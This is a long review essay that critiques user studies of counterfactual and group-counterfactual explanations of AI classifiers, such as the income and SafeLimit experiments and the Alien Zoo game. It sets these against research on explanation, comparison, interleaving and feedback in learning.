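The experiment's clearest result was that people's accuracy rose from 79.5% in training to 82.9% in the test phase, or by about 1.4 cases in 40. Chance differences among participants are very unlikely to explain the improvement (p < 0.001). Warren and colleagues had predicted that reading explanations of any kind would produce it.

Unlike the SafeLimit study, the experiment had no condition with correctness feedback alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the right answers. The researchers describe the single condition as essentially the control condition, but it is a control only for testing whether group counterfactuals work better than single ones.

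Correctness feedback alone could plausibly explain a gain of this size. For instance, the incomes date from 1994, when $50,000 was a much better salary than it is now. A participant who starts with today's salaries in mind will put too many people above $50,000, and a series of red crosses would soon correct that without a hint about hours or education.

The rise may not reflect learning. Every participant saw the same 40 cases in training and the same other 40 in the test, so if the test cases happened to be a little easier, scores would have risen even among participants who learned nothing. The way the researchers chose the cases made a difference in difficulty more likely. They picked all 40 people for the test at random, but for training they picked only eight at random and added four neighbours to each. One awkward person in training therefore brought along four similar and probably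 awkward neighbours.

The usual remedy is to swap the training and test cases for half the participants, so that any difference in difficulty between the two sets cancels out. The small p-value does not rule out such a difference, because it only shows that people reliably did better on those 40 test cases than on those 40 training cases.

This doesn't affect the comparison between conditions in the same way, because people in all three conditions faced the same cases. An easier test phase would have raised everyone's scores, but it could also have made the conditions harder to tell apart if it brought people closer to the maximum score.

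### The ceiling effect as an explanation

Warren and colleagues argue that their differences were small because people were right about 80% of the time in training and so had little room to improve. They expect larger effects in subjects that people know less about, or where the features interact in more complicated ways.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the subject was familiar and common sense usually led to the classifier's answer. Some of the remaining errors may have been unavoidable, since the classifier was so unsure about these cases and nobody could work out how it operated from 40 examples. If someone who had learned the classifier's behaviour very well could reach only 88%, for example, the participants' 83% was already close to the practical limit.

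On the other hand, participants still got about seven of the 40 test cases wrong. Scores in each condition had a standard deviation of around ten percentage points, so the better participants were getting 37 right, and the researchers' own figures do not suggest that most people were crowded against the top of the scale. There was enough room for a hint worth two or three cases to have made a visible difference. A ceiling also tends to push the conditions together, which cannot explain why the condition with the hint came out below the one without it. (Chance explains that well enough.)

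It is also unclear whether people were as accurate "from the outset" as the researchers say. The 79.5% is an average over all 40 training cases, and participants received feedback from the first one onwards. Someone who got 65% of the first ten right and 84% of the remaining thirty would have about the same average. There would then have been plenty to learn, but most of the learning would have happened early in training, and a comparison of the two phases would have missed it. The researchers could settle this by calculating scores for the first few cases from the data they already have.

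A ceiling effect may explain why an experiment failed to detect a benefit, but it is not evidence that the benefit exists. If the test was too easy, nobody yet knows whether the hint works, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's statement that the study provides "firm empirical support" for group counterfactuals. The researchers' prediction about harder subjects is worth testing. An experiment could use an unfamiliar subject, or keep the income task and include cases where the classifier goes against common sense.

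### How much the hint could have helped

This hint could give participants little help, even in a harder task. Every training screen in the hint condition had the same sentence, which described the person shown, such as Tim, as part of a group of people with similar characteristics. There were eight groups, but the hint did not distinguish between them, so it could not help a participant decide whether Tim belonged with the person on the previous screen or with someone seen 15 screens earlier. Participants could learn from it only that there were groups to look for, and they had that information by the third or fourth case.

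Finding the groups was hard because a participant had to remember pairs of target values, such as 50 hours and a bachelor's degree, notice when a pair came up again several screens later, and work out what the people with that pair had in common. The members of some groups may have had little in common that a participant would notice, because Hamming distance is a crude measure of similarity. A label such as "group A", a list of the other members, or a mention of the shared target values would have made the task much easier. The hint condition differed from the group condition by one unchanging sentence, so it is not surprising that the scores were so close.

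The test phase gave participants few chances to use what they had found, because the 40 people in it were a new random selection and did not have to resemble any of the eight groups. Knowing what would put Tom, Mary and Joe over $50,000 may help with a new person much like Tom, but it is little use for a widowed farmer of 68 or a young woman in the armed forces, who may be on a different part of the decision boundary.

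In this respect the test was harder than the situation that inspired it. A dairy farmer who has seen the same explanation for five cows will mostly want to apply it to a sixth cow of the same kind. To measure whether the hint helps with that, an experiment would need to test people on new members of the trained groups as well as on unrelated cases. If the hint helped only with the new members, people would have learned about the groups and not about the classifier in general. If it helped with neither, the evidence against the hint would be much stronger than it is now. The published results give a single accuracy score for the whole test phase, so readers cannot tell which of these possibilities is correct.

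### When similar cases came close together

After the main analysis, the researchers checked whether some orders of the training cases helped participants more than others. The computer had shuffled the cases, so the five members of a set sometimes appeared close together and sometimes far apart. The researchers calculated a gap score for each set, which was low when its members were close together, and compared it with participants' accuracy on that set during training.

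| Condition | Correlation between gap score and training accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single counterfactuals | −0.43 |
| Group counterfactuals | −0.38 |
| Group counterfactuals with hint | −0.69 |

A negative correlation means people did better on sets whose members came closer together. The correlation was strongest in the hint condition, so Warren and colleagues suggest that systems show grouped cases in an unbroken sequence. They acknowledge that the correlations do not establish a cause.

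Each correlation is based on only eight points, one for each set. With so few points, a correlation of this type has to be stronger than about −0.74 to be statistically significant, and none of the three is that strong. The difference between −0.69 and −0.38 could also easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the order mattered more to people who had the hint.

The sets probably also differed very little in their gaps. In a random order of 40 cases, the distance from the first member of a set to the last averages 27 places, with a standard deviation of about 7. Each condition has only eight points, one for each set, which implies that the researchers averaged each set's gap score over all the participants in that condition. Averaging over 69 people would reduce the standard deviation to less than one place. Accuracy on a set depends heavily on how hard its five people are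 to classify, and the sets differ much more in difficulty than in spacing, so a correlation between gap and accuracy is likely to be mostly noise.

A better analysis would compare participants on the same set. Some people happened to see Tom's group close together and others saw it spread out, so comparing them would hold the group's difficulty constant. With eight sets and around 69 people in each condition, this would give more than 500 observations per condition instead of eight.

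Even if the correlations are real, they may have nothing to do with group counterfactuals, because a similar one appeared among people who read single counterfactuals and had no shared target values to notice. The classifier put all five members of a set in the same class, so a participant who has just seen that one married craftsman was "under" can guess "under" for another married craftsman on the next screen and will usually be right. This requires only correctness feedback and remembering the previous screen. It would raise accuracy during training, which is what the researchers measured here, without necessarily improving answers in the test phase, where similar people no longer came in sets and participants didn't see the previous answer.

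## Why grouping similar cases might help people learn

The experiment left open whether the group hint works, but its designers had psychological reasons to expect that it would. Warren and colleagues looked for earlier research on people who receive the same explanation repeatedly for different cases and found none, so they relied on studies of related questions. Spelled out step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

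1. People prefer explanations that cover many cases, and a group counterfactual covers five.
2. One explanation used five times is easier to remember than five different ones.
3. Learners who know that certain cases belong together will compare them.
4. By comparing them, learners find out what the cases have in common, and can apply it to new cases.

There is some evidence for each step, but most of it comes from tasks that made comparison much easier than the income task did.

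### Preferring a broad explanation and learning from one

*Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016) reviews experiments on what people consider a good explanation. In one, participants explained the symptoms of a woman called Cheryl, who was nauseous, tired and gaining weight. She might be pregnant, or she might have a stomach virus and glandular fever and have stopped exercising. Participants told only about the nausea tended to choose the virus, but those told about all three symptoms strongly preferred pregnancy, which is simpler (one assumption instead of three) and broader (it covers every symptom).

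One condition is often likelier than three at once, so other experiments told participants how common each disease was, to separate a preference for simplicity from good reasoning about probability. Most people still preferred one disease to a combination of two until the combination was ten times as likely. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies in which 766 participants relied on simplicity more when aiming for accuracy than when aiming for efficiency, so the preference isn't necessarily laziness.

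Breadth is harder to separate from probability. The best direct evidence in Lombrozo's review is a study in which researchers told participants that a patient definitely had a disease. Participants still considered the disease a better explanation if it accounted for three symptoms instead of one.

However, most of this research avoids cases where an explanation covers more people by being less precise, as a group counterfactual does if its target rises from 50 hours to 60. Each screen explains only one person, so learners also have to notice that the explanation applies to others. In the income study, people found group counterfactuals more satisfying than single ones only when they had the hint. This is consistent with people valuing breadth only once someone points it out, although the differences were small and uncertain.

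Even a strong preference would not show that people learn more. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, report that people find explanations more satisfying when they think they are learning from them, but that these impressions are not always accurate. Lombrozo describes experiments in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad psychological explanations seem better to non-experts.

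The evidence on learning mostly concerns people who come up with explanations themselves. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) showed adults pictures of eight robots, four called Glorps and four called Drents. Body shape was an obvious clue but worked for only six of the robots. Foot shape worked for all eight, because the Glorps' feet were pointed at the bottom and the Drents' were flat, but this was harder to spot because every robot had different feet. People who had to explain why each robot was a Glorp or a Drent found the foot rule more often than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely.

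Looking for a broad rule can also hinder learning. Lombrozo reports a later experiment in which some participants could classify everything correctly only by memorising individual items. Those who had to explain the categories learned more slowly and made more mistakes, apparently because they kept searching for a rule that didn't exist. The income classifier may be a similar case, since it combined many small decision trees and the researchers chose people it was unsure about. Hinting that there is a pattern could lead some learners to look for one that is too simple.

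### How much a repeated explanation saves

Group counterfactuals could greatly reduce how much a learner has to remember. Each of the 40 training explanations had two target values, so a learner could see up to 80 different values with single counterfactuals, but only 16, in eight pairs, with group counterfactuals. She benefits only if she notices the repetition, though, and she still has to remember which kind of person goes with which pair.

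Nobody measured whether group counterfactuals were easier to remember. In the memory check at the end of the income study, participants saw a list of ten features and had to pick out five that the system used. They did not have to recall any target values.

An experiment with 51 children aged five and six suggests that remembering the cases may not be enough. Zheng and Gentner (2026), in *Comparison helps children form broad explanations*, showed the children pictures of four gardens, one at a time. Two had red soil and grew sick carrots, and two had brown soil and grew healthy ones. Each garden with sick carrots also had its own problem (a broken sprinkler in one and a shady tree in the other), so children could blame the soil for both or find a separate cause for each.

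The experimenter asked all the children why some carrots were sick, then went through the gardens again to check their memory. Afterwards, the experimenter left each picture on the table for half the children and took it away for the others. The children then made predictions about four new gardens in which the soils and objects were swapped. Those who could still see the original gardens made an average of 3.41 predictions out of 4 that fitted the soil explanation, compared with 1.16 for those who could not. Almost all the children in both groups had remembered which gardens were sick, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap.

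The children with the pictures could also look at them while making their predictions, so some of their advantage may have come from having the examples in front of them. People in the income study's test phase did not have examples to look at.

### Whether belonging together leads to comparison

*Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the study closest to the argument for group hints. It again used eight robots, with two rules that worked for all of them (feet and antennae) and two that worked for six (body shape, and whether the robot had elbows or knees). All eight robots stayed on the screen with their names throughout. Some people had to explain why robots were Glorps or Drents, and others had to list similarities and differences, either between two robots or among all four in a category. Afterwards, everyone wrote down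 any patterns they had found and rated how much they had explained and compared.

| Experiment | Participants | Who found a rule that worked for all eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | More people if they had to explain, fewer if they had to compare pairs |
| 2 | 497 | More people if they explained than if they compared, and more if they compared whole categories than if they compared pairs |
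| 3 | 284 | More people if they explained than if they compared or wrote down their thoughts, with no clear difference between comparing whole categories and comparing pairs |

Anyone who compares two Glorps will see that their feet are different, and may conclude that feet don't matter. With three or four Glorps, it becomes obvious that the feet are all pointed. In the first experiment, only eight of the 39 people who just compared pairs found such a rule. This is a good argument for explaining cases in groups, but the experimental support is mixed. Comparing whole categories was clearly better than comparing pairs in the second experiment (p = 0.003), but in the third there was only a weak tendency in the same direction (p = 0.34).

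People who had to explain the categories also reported comparing the robots more, and in the first two experiments they reported more comparison than people told to compare. In the third, the odds of finding an exact rule were about 2.5 times as high for people who explained as for people who wrote down their thoughts, and still 2.1 times as high after adjusting for how much they said they had compared whole categories. Comparison therefore seems to account for only part of the benefit. Even that part is uncertain, because people rated their own comparing after reporting the rules, and those who had found a rule may have remembered more comparing.

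Everyone in these experiments had more help than the group hint provides. They knew the name of each group and could see all its members, yet many missed the exact rules. The third experiment also tested something quite like a hint by having some people write down their thoughts about one robot at a time, and others about all four Glorps or Drents together. Those who considered four at a time reported comparing whole categories more (5.7 on a seven-point scale, against 4.9). But across the whole experiment, studying robots in groups did not reliably help people find an exact rule (p = 0.69). Drawing attention to a group probably makes people compare its members, but the comparison may not lead them to the right answer.

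Zheng and Gentner's third experiment suggests that children, too, need a reason to look for a pattern. The children could still see the gardens, but the experimenter did not ask them for an explanation before they made their predictions. Eight of 26 based all four predictions on the soil, compared with 19 of 26 in the first experiment who could see the gardens and had tried to explain the sick carrots. The income study's participants were more like the children in the third experiment, because they read explanations and never had to produce any.

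The name of a group can also affect what people find. Edwards and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two groups of robots were called either "Glorps" and "Drents" or "indoor" and "outdoor" robots. With the meaningful names, people who had to explain the categories were more likely to find the rule about feet than the one about antennae, presumably because a robot's feet have to suit the ground it walks on. With the made-up names, they were more likely to find the antennae rule. The phrase "a group of people with similar characteristics" gives a learner no such clue. "Part-time workers with degrees" would, but it also nearly states the pattern.

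### What a comparison can reveal

A learner who does compare the five people in a set will find plenty that they share, because the researchers chose them for being alike. They may all be married craftsmen born in the United States, but she cannot tell from this which of these facts, if any, affected the classifier's decision. Comparison also brings out imperfect patterns as well as exact ones. In two of the robot experiments, studying the robots in groups made people more likely to report the rules that worked for only six of the eight.

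To learn a decision boundary, people also have to know how the "unders" differ from the "overs". In the second robot experiment, people who reported more comparison between Glorps and Drents were more likely to find an exact rule, but comparison within a category had no clear link to finding one. The counterfactual partly provides this contrast because it includes two features that would have put Tom on the other side. A learner who uses the group to decide whom the explanation applies to, and the counterfactual to decide which features matter, could learn something that neither provides alone. I think this is the best argument for group hints, but the learner has to do a lot of work.

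The task format may also make grouping less helpful. People in the robot experiments did not guess, whereas people in the income task guessed and then saw the answer. In *Comparison-Based Learning of Relational Categories (You'll Never Guess)*, Patterson and Kurtz (2019) studied categories that depend on how the parts of an item relate to each other. They report that simply showing people two items from the same category in an ordinary classification task gave no advantage, although theories of comparison predict one.

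### Similar cases together or mixed

If comparison matters, the order of the cases should matter too. In blocked practice, learners see all the examples of one category before moving to the next, while in interleaved practice the categories alternate. In an experiment by Kornell and Bjork, people saw six landscapes by each of 12 painters, with six painters' work in blocks and the other six painters' work interleaved. They were better at recognising new paintings by the artists whose work had been interleaved.

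Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 238 comparisons of interleaving with blocking from 59 papers, with 8,466 participants. On average, interleaving raised test scores by 0.42 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.67 for paintings, 0.35 for photographs and 0.34 for mathematical tasks, but blocking was better by 0.39 for words. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduces the average benefit to 0.29.

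A common theory is that people who see two different categories in a row notice what distinguishes them, while people who see the same category twice notice what its members share. Interleaving should then help most when the categories are easy to confuse, and the meta-analysis supports this. The benefit was larger when different categories looked alike and when the members of each category varied. It was also larger when one item followed another immediately (0.73) than when there was a pause of 10 or 30 seconds (0.22). Blocking works better when it is hard to see what the members share at all. In one experiment where blocking did better, people learned categories such as "is loud" or "can fly" from words such as "eagle" and "cave".

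Warren and colleagues suggest showing grouped cases in an unbroken sequence, partly because they found that spacing correlated with training accuracy. Whether this is good advice depends on what people need to learn. Seeing Tom, Mary and Joe in a row should make it much easier to notice that they have the same target values. But the income study used people close to the decision boundary, so the "unders" and "overs" resembled each other, and each class contained four different sets. Interleaving works best under these conditions. Blocks could therefore help people learn about the sets but leave them no better, or even worse, at telling the two classes apart. A compromise would be to follow a set of craftsmen classed as "under" with one classed as "over", so that learners could make both kinds of comparison.

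The random order in the income study was good for neither purpose. Each set's five members were scattered among 40 positions, so successive members were on average 41/6, or about 6.8, positions apart. The next person after Tom had a 4 in 39 chance, or about 10%, of belonging to his set, and roughly one gap in five was longer than ten positions. At that distance, "Tom is part of a group" helps only learners who can recall the other members unaided, and they will rarely manage that with seven other sets to track.

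Research on interleaving has since moved towards the classroom, and *Using Interleaving to Promote Inductive Learning in Educational Contexts* (Richter, Nemeth and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work. Learners' preferences are a poor guide to the best order, because most people prefer blocks even for material they would learn better by interleaving. The farmers who wanted one explanation for several cows may be right that it would help them treat the herd, but their preference is likewise weak evidence that they would learn more from it.

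The size of any effect is hard to predict for the people in the income study, who were 41 on average. In the meta-analysis, interleaving helped younger groups more, but the analysis of age only covered groups with average ages between 9.5 and 37.

### What explanations add to feedback in education

Education researchers have long compared the kinds of feedback in the ladder described earlier. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015), in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes*, combined 70 results from 40 studies.

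| Feedback after each question | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 |
| The correct answer | 0.32 |
| Elaborated feedback, such as an explanation | 0.49 |

The advantage of elaborated feedback was greatest for higher-order learning, which demands more than recalling facts. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) later found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 uses of digital feedback. Both studies found that feedback on a computer usually helps, but an average over so many kinds of feedback doesn't show how much the explanations contribute.

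When a classifier has only two classes, telling people their answer is wrong also tells them the correct one, so the relevant baseline is 0.32. On these figures, adding an explanation to the correct answer raises scores by about 0.17 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different sets of studies and individual results ranged from −0.78 to 2.29. In the income study, where test scores had a standard deviation of around ten percentage points, the gain would be 1.7 points, or less than one case in 40. An experiment would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

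Learning how a classifier behaves is like schoolwork in some ways: people answer a question, see the correct answer and perhaps a comment, and later try new questions. But at school the comment usually includes something pupils can use again. A pupil who learns why she should have inverted the second fraction can do the same whenever she divides fractions. The sentence about Tom's 50 hours is true of Tom, and a group counterfactual extends it to four more people, but the learner can't tell from either how far it applies beyond them.

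## The right answer alone compared with the right answer plus an explanation

Research in schools suggests that pupils learn a subject a little better when the right answer comes with an explanation. Researchers have also studied whether this is true of people learning how a program behaves. In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict how a program would answer questions about pictures. People's predictions improved when they saw the program's actual answer right after each guess, but the explanations the researchers tried did not help.

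Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated app that recommended insulin doses to people with diabetes. Some participants read rule-based explanations of the app's advice, others saw examples, and a control group had no explanation. Warren and colleagues report that the rules helped people identify the feature that had decided a recommendation and made them feel that they understood the app better. But neither kind of explanation helped them predict the doses, and participants tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong. To learn a decision boundary, people need to know the value at which the decision changes as well as which feature matters.

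*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) describes another early negative result. In a 2022 experiment by Dai and colleagues, people did about equally well with counterfactuals and with plain descriptions of the outcome, in both a farming task and an abstract one.

### A gain over the right answer

The SafeLimit study found a benefit from adding an explanation. After each of the 40 training cases, all 127 participants saw the app's verdict on whether someone was over the alcohol limit. The 43 people in the control group saw only the verdict. Another 43 also read a causal explanation, such as John being over the limit because he drank 5 units, and the other 41 read a counterfactual explanation.

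Warren and colleagues made each counterfactual by changing one feature in steps, such as one unit of alcohol or 15 minutes of drinking time, until the app's answer changed. The target value was therefore never more than one step past the decision boundary, whereas the targets in the income study could be much further away.

| | Right answer only | With causal explanation | With counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
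| Accuracy over both phases | 59.0% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Satisfaction, sum of eight ratings | 25.9 | 22.8 | 27.8 |
| Trust, sum of eight ratings | 23.1 | 20.2 | 26.2 |

People who read counterfactuals were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the control group (p = 0.003), or nearly two cases in 40. The causal group's accuracy fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Nobody did very well. Half the cases were over the limit, so always pressing the same button would have scored 50%.

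The published statistics are inconsistent about the size of the benefit. The paper reports 0.22 standard deviations, but the averages and standard deviations in the same paragraph imply about 0.57, and the F of 5.63 for the three groups implies about 0.7. If the printed standard deviations are right, the difference would still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests.

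These averages combine the training and test phases, and the gap between the groups did not change reliably from one phase to the other (F = 0.76, p = 0.47). Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy in both phases without causing any learning between them. But participants always guessed before they saw an explanation, and saw none at all in the test, so the benefit in both phases had to come from explanations of earlier cases. The gap would be about the same in both phases if people did most of their learning in the first ten or fifteen cases.

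All three groups improved between training and test. Half the participants saw the two sets of cases in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the improvement, unlike in the income study. Each test screen named one feature for the participant to consider, and people improved only on gender and on whether the stomach was full or empty. They did not improve on units of alcohol, body weight or drinking time, whichever message they had read.

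One likely reason is that gender and stomach had two values each, while the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different drinking times. This may be an argument for group counterfactuals. If Tom, Mary and Joe all have a target of 50 hours, a learner can treat working hours as two categories, under 50 and at least 50, which she can't do if their targets are 50, 62 and 45.

*Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024) is a journal article that extends this work. Warren's thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI*, adds two experiments, with 136 and 211 participants. Taking all three together, it concludes that counterfactuals improve people's understanding and are slightly better than causal explanations, and that people prefer them.

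### When the explanation contains a better answer

Counterfactuals made a much bigger difference in the Alien Zoo, a game in which players feed a pack of 20 aliens for 12 rounds. In each round, they choose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model predicts how many aliens they gain or lose with that mixture. The model outputs a number, so it isn't a classifier. After every second round, all players see their last two choices and the results. In the original experiments by Kuhl and colleagues, players in the counterfactual group also saw, for each choice, a slightly different mixture that would have worked better.

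In the first experiment, with 39 people, growth depended on a combination of three plants. By the last round, nobody in the control group had raised their pack above the minimum of two aliens, while the average pack in the counterfactual group was growing. The second experiment, with 43 people, used a simpler rule. More leaves of one plant, up to five, made the pack grow faster, but only if the player also chose one or two leaves of another. Some control players now made progress, but from the fifth round on, the counterfactual group was ahead by about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

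The control group in this game received less information than the one in the SafeLimit study. Its players saw the results of their own choices but never saw a better choice, so the counterfactual gave the other group part of the answer as well as an explanation. If a player picks two leaves of every plant and reads that three leaves of the second plant would have been better, she can enter that mixture in the next round and gain more aliens without having worked out anything about the plants. A SafeLimit participant can't do this, because John's target value doesn't help with the next person unless the participant has learned something from it.

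The survey after the game suggests that some players just copied. When asked which of the five plants mattered, the counterfactual group correctly identified 3.2 with the simpler rule and the control group 3.0, a difference well within chance. With the harder rule, the scores were 3.0 and 1.9, so the counterfactual group probably learned more in that version.

A later experiment makes it easier to separate copying from learning. *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) used the simpler rule again and divided 161 players into four groups, with 158 players included in the analysis. The first group saw upward counterfactuals, which describe a choice that would have been better. The second saw downward counterfactuals, which describe a worse choice. The third saw one of each after every second round, and the control group saw only their own past choices and results.

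| | Control | Downward | Mixed | Upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packs compared with control | – | No clear difference | Larger in the last 5 rounds | Larger from round 4 |
| Correct answers about which plants matter, out of 10 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Rating of the feedback, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

From the fourth round on, the upward group was ahead of the control group by at least one standard deviation. This figure overstates what players gained in any one round, because aliens accumulate and an early discovery continues to help in later rounds.

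Kuhl and colleagues explain the result by "regulatory fit", the idea that people are more motivated by information that matches their goal, in this case doing better. Copying is a simpler explanation. A downward counterfactual also shows which plants matter, because a player who reads that fewer leaves of the second plant would have been worse can infer that more might be better. But she has to make that inference herself, and the downward group gained nothing measurable over the control group. The upward group had far more aliens than the control group but answered no more questions about the plants correctly. (The control group's score is probably too high, because the analysis left out people who answered "I do not know", and many control players did.)

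Whether a counterfactual is upward or downward should matter less in a prediction task such as the income study, because neither kind contains the answer to the next case.

### Placebic and actionable explanations

None of these experiments shows whether the content of an explanation matters, or whether people simply pay more attention when they have something to read. Placebic explanations, which add no information, help to separate these two effects. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience to them was small. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several later studies with AI systems. In one, by Eiband and colleagues, placebic and real explanations equally raised people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices. In another, placebic explanations made people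 more likely to agree with a classifier.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen wanted to know whether people also learn from explanations. Their task was about Social Security, the US public pension, which people can start to draw at any age from 62 to 70. Those who wait receive larger monthly payments, but fewer of them. Participants read about fictional single people and couples, including each person's age, lifespan and basic monthly benefit, and used sliders to choose the starting ages that would bring in the most money. The right answers came from a free online calculator.

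The task is to choose an age rather than a class, and the right answer is more informative than "under" or "over". Someone who chooses 64 and sees that the answer is 70 knows the size and direction of her error. All 189 participants saw the optimal ages and their own errors after each of the ten practice scenarios and the ten test scenarios that followed. During practice, one group of 63 saw only this, while the other two groups of 63 also read a message beside each answer.

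For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The actionable message instead connected the answer to a fact about the person, who has a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments.

| Average error per choice, in years | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
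| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
| Improvement | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

In the test, the actionable group made smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Both groups had messages to read, so the difference must have come from what the messages said.

It is less certain whether the actionable explanations added anything to the right answers. The group that read them was off by 0.35 years less than the group that saw only the answers, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The p-value is 0.073 after correcting for three comparisons. Without the correction, it would be about 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage would run from roughly half a month to eight months.

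The result is slightly different when measured by the participants' bonus pay, with the actionable group doing significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.036). A perfect choice earned the full bonus, each year of error cost a quarter of it, and an error of four years or more earned nothing. But bonus pay is based on the same 18 choices, so it is not a second piece of evidence. The explanations probably reduced the error by about a third of a year per choice.

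The placebic explanations did not help. Shymanski and colleagues found that the placebic group's errors were equivalent, within a margin of half a year, to those of the group without explanations (p = 0.036). The placebic group did slightly worse, perhaps by chance, though reading empty messages may also have used up some of the seven and a half minutes participants had for each set of ten scenarios. In an earlier study by the same team, people learning to solve chess puzzles also did significantly better on tests after actionable explanations than after placebic ones.

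Most of the actionable group's lead was already present during practice, when its error was 0.28 years smaller than that of the group without explanations. As in the SafeLimit study, people may have learned quickly from the first few messages. But there was no test before the first message, so the actionable group may also have happened to include people who were better at the task.

People continued to see the right answers during the test, so everyone could go on learning and the test did not measure only what they had learned in practice. By the last scenario, someone in the group without explanations had seen the answers to 19 others, which could have allowed that group to catch up. The result therefore does not show how well people would do without feedback, which the test phases of the SafeLimit and income studies measured.

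The actionable messages had an advantage over a counterfactual about Tom's working hours because they gave reasons that applied to other people. A long lifespan, for example, is a reason for anyone to file later. Some messages also contained facts that a learner would have found very hard to guess from the answers alone. For a couple with long lifespans and very different benefits, the best ages to file might be 67 and 70. The message explained that the spouse with the lower benefit would receive a spousal benefit, which stops growing at 67.

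The researchers wrote these messages themselves to match the calculator's rules. The experiment is therefore evidence that good explanations can add something to right answers, but much weaker evidence that automatically generated counterfactuals do.

### Fitting the explanation to the learner

Even an informative explanation may not help much if the learner already knows what it says. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, therefore tried to predict learners' mistakes and explain them. Their participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor group activities.

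Many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, but the AI system suggests pilates. An ordinary, one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: it is gentle enough for her, it builds strength and flexibility, and people usually do it indoors in groups. The contrastive explanation names resistance training as the popular choice, then focuses on the difference between the two exercises, which is that pilates does more for flexibility.

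To find the popular mistake, the researchers fitted a simple model to laypeople's answers and took the exercise it rated highest apart from the AI's suggestion. They then fitted a similar model to an exercise scientist's choices and used its weights to compare that exercise with the AI's suggestion on intensity, goals and preferences. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help their group received, and then another five alone. The researchers adjusted the final scores for how well people had done at the start.

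| Help with the 14 middle questions | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Suggestion with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the learner's own choice, shown after choosing | 43% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the likely mistake | 47% |

In an analysis of 628 people, participants scored higher with explanations of the likely mistake than with one-sided explanations. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.02), or less than half a question out of five. One-sided explanations were not significantly better than no help after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of explaining the likely mistake over explaining a random alternative was also uncertain (p = 0.09), so some of the benefit may come from comparing any two exercises. People who scored high on a questionnaire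 about open-minded thinking got 52% right after explanations of the likely mistake, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

This experiment does not show what explanations add to right answers, because the group without help saw no answers and no group saw the AI's suggestions without an explanation. The suggestions were also deliberately wrong on four of the 14 questions, and Buçinca and colleagues describe no feedback telling participants which four. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more useful here, because both groups saw the same suggestions and only the explanations differed.

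The result suggests a way to improve counterfactual hints. In the income study, the target values depended only on the classifier and the data. A learner who clicked "over" for Tom because he has a degree might read that he would need to work 50 hours, but not why his degree wasn't enough. An explanation aimed at her mistake would compare Tom with a graduate whom the classifier puts over $50,000.

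Another approach is to let learners choose their own counterfactuals. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) with 64 students, mostly new to explainable AI. The students had half an hour to work out how a classifier used five features labelled A to E, three of which affected its output. They could pick any of ten cases and generate ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. One group could use sliders to choose which features were likely to change. The computer moved the sliders at random for a second group, and the settings stayed fixed for a third.

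Afterwards, the students named the features that mattered, classified new cases, and picked the change that would reverse a decision. The three groups did not differ significantly on these questions or in their satisfaction with the explanations. Students who controlled the sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration. However, with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences between two groups, of around 0.9 standard deviations.

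Since all 64 students saw counterfactuals, the study can't show whether counterfactuals teach anything. Kölmel and colleagues point out that earlier studies often found benefits from interactive explanations when the people using them had also received more information, a problem that also affects comparisons with a control group. To avoid this, they let every group generate as many counterfactuals as it wanted, so that the main difference between groups was control over the explanations.

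### What the control groups knew

The benefit of an explanation looks larger or smaller depending on what people without it can see.

| Experiment | What the control group saw | Advantage of the explanation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhl and colleagues, upward counterfactuals | Results of its own choices | More than 1, from round 4 |
| Buçinca and colleagues, likely mistake | No answers | 0.65 |
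| Warren and colleagues, counterfactuals | The right answer | About 0.6 |
| Shymanski and colleagues, actionable messages | The right answer and its own error | About 0.4 |

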